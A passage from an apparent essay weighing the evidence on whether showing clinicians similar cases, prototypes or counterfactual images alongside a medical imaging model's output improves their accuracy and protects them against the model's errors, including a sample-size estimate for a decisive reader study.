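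Clinicians' opinions of the similar cases also did not match how much they benefited here. The six residents rated the cases as more useful than the ten specialists did, yet none of the residents became more accurate, while six of the specialists did. The sonographers' opinions seemed a better guide to whether they benefited. It therefore remains unclear whether clinicians know what helps them, and until that is settled, satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for counting errors.

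In 2025, Cabitza and others tested a "judicial protocol", which shows clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that ten clinicians were more accurate with this protocol than with a single prediction, and that their trust better matched the reliability of the advice. The fourth premise requires this kind of improvement, though ten clinicians is a small sample. Because the protocol always shows the evidence against the diagnosis, the result does not support displays that omit it, such as the one for skin disease.

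### A review that favours examples

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers, and concluded that example-based methods gave the most consistently positive results. They suggest that comparing examples makes clinicians weigh alternatives, while a highlighted region only draws their attention to part of the image. The conclusion rests on 11 studies of example-based methods, few of which tested anything like a row of similar patients, though a supporter of case-based explanations could reasonably cite the review as the best available summary of the evidence.

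The category of example-based explanations includes counterfactual images, which don't show other patients. They account for five of the category's ten uses in the review's list of methods, and prototype networks account for two.

The strongest evidence comes from a study of counterfactuals. Mertes and others randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap, and the counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is the only study in the review with both random assignment to separate groups and a sample size calculated in advance. However, the participants were not medical experts, even though the review is about clinicians' evaluations, and people could report higher trust and satisfaction while following every wrong output.

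The review also describes two results as more favourable to examples, or less alarming, than the original papers do. It calls the rise from 78.8% to 80.9% in the fracture experiment significant. It also says that the prototypes for lung nodules increased radiologists' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, although confidence in the correct ones had stayed level.

Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations protect clinicians against a model's errors.

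| Result for safety | Studies | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | Both by Cabitza and others: similar X-rays without a prediction, and evidence for and against |
| Mixed | 1 | Attribute scores and prototypes for lung nodules |
| No effect | 1 | Coloured heatmaps for orthopaedists |
| Negative | 2 | Several explanation formats, with 86% compliance on misclassified cases; increasingly detailed explanations of breast images |

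One of the two positive results comes from the experiment that showed doctors no predictions, so it could not test whether they accept wrong ones. The only other direct evidence on the safety of explanations by example is one favourable study with ten readers and one less favourable study with six.

The other studies in the review show the effect of adding an explanation when clinicians already have a prediction. In an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, accuracy in grading brain tumours rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The additional gain from the heatmap was not significant. The sonographers showed the same pattern with prototypes, which suggests that it has more to do with explanations in general than with any one kind. An explanation may have little room to improve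 accuracy once clinicians have a good prediction.

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians progressively more information about a model's reading of breast images, starting with the diagnosis, then adding probabilities and the location of the tumour. The fuller explanations did not always improve trust or accuracy. None of the displays included similar cases, so the study is not direct evidence against showing them, but it is a reason to doubt that adding them can do no harm.

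Most of the 51 studies are small (33 had ten clinicians or fewer), and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias. They also found far better results for how clinicians feel about explanations than for how safely they use them. Of the studies that measured trust, 73% reported an improvement, compared with two of the six that measured safety.

### What a decisive experiment would need

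Wrong outputs are the scarce resource in these experiments. Suppose that clinicians reject half of a model's wrong outputs when they see the output alone, and that similar cases raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, an experiment needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384$$

decisions on wrong outputs for each display. The lung nodule experiment had 36. The one on skin disease had about 310 per display from lay people and about 95 from physicians. Decisions by the same reader also tend to resemble one another, so the true requirement is higher than the formula indicates.

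If a model is wrong 10% of the time, readers would have to make 3,840 decisions with each display to see 384 wrong outputs. Researchers can reduce that number by including a higher share of errors, as Gallée and colleagues did when they made half of the outputs wrong. But radiologists who notice that the software is wrong half the time will probably stop relying on it, and their behaviour would be a poor guide to how they treat software that is right 90% of the time. A compromise is to use a moderate share of errors and recruit more readers.

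The choice of errors matters as much as their number. If the errors are all obvious, clinicians will reject them with or without similar cases, and the experiment will find no difference. To test whether similar cases help, a study needs errors where the displayed cases appear to support the model's output, such as the untreated pneumothorax beside seven normal chests. A clinician may be less likely to look for the leaked air when all seven cases suggest that the lung is healthy. None of these reader studies separated such errors from the rest.
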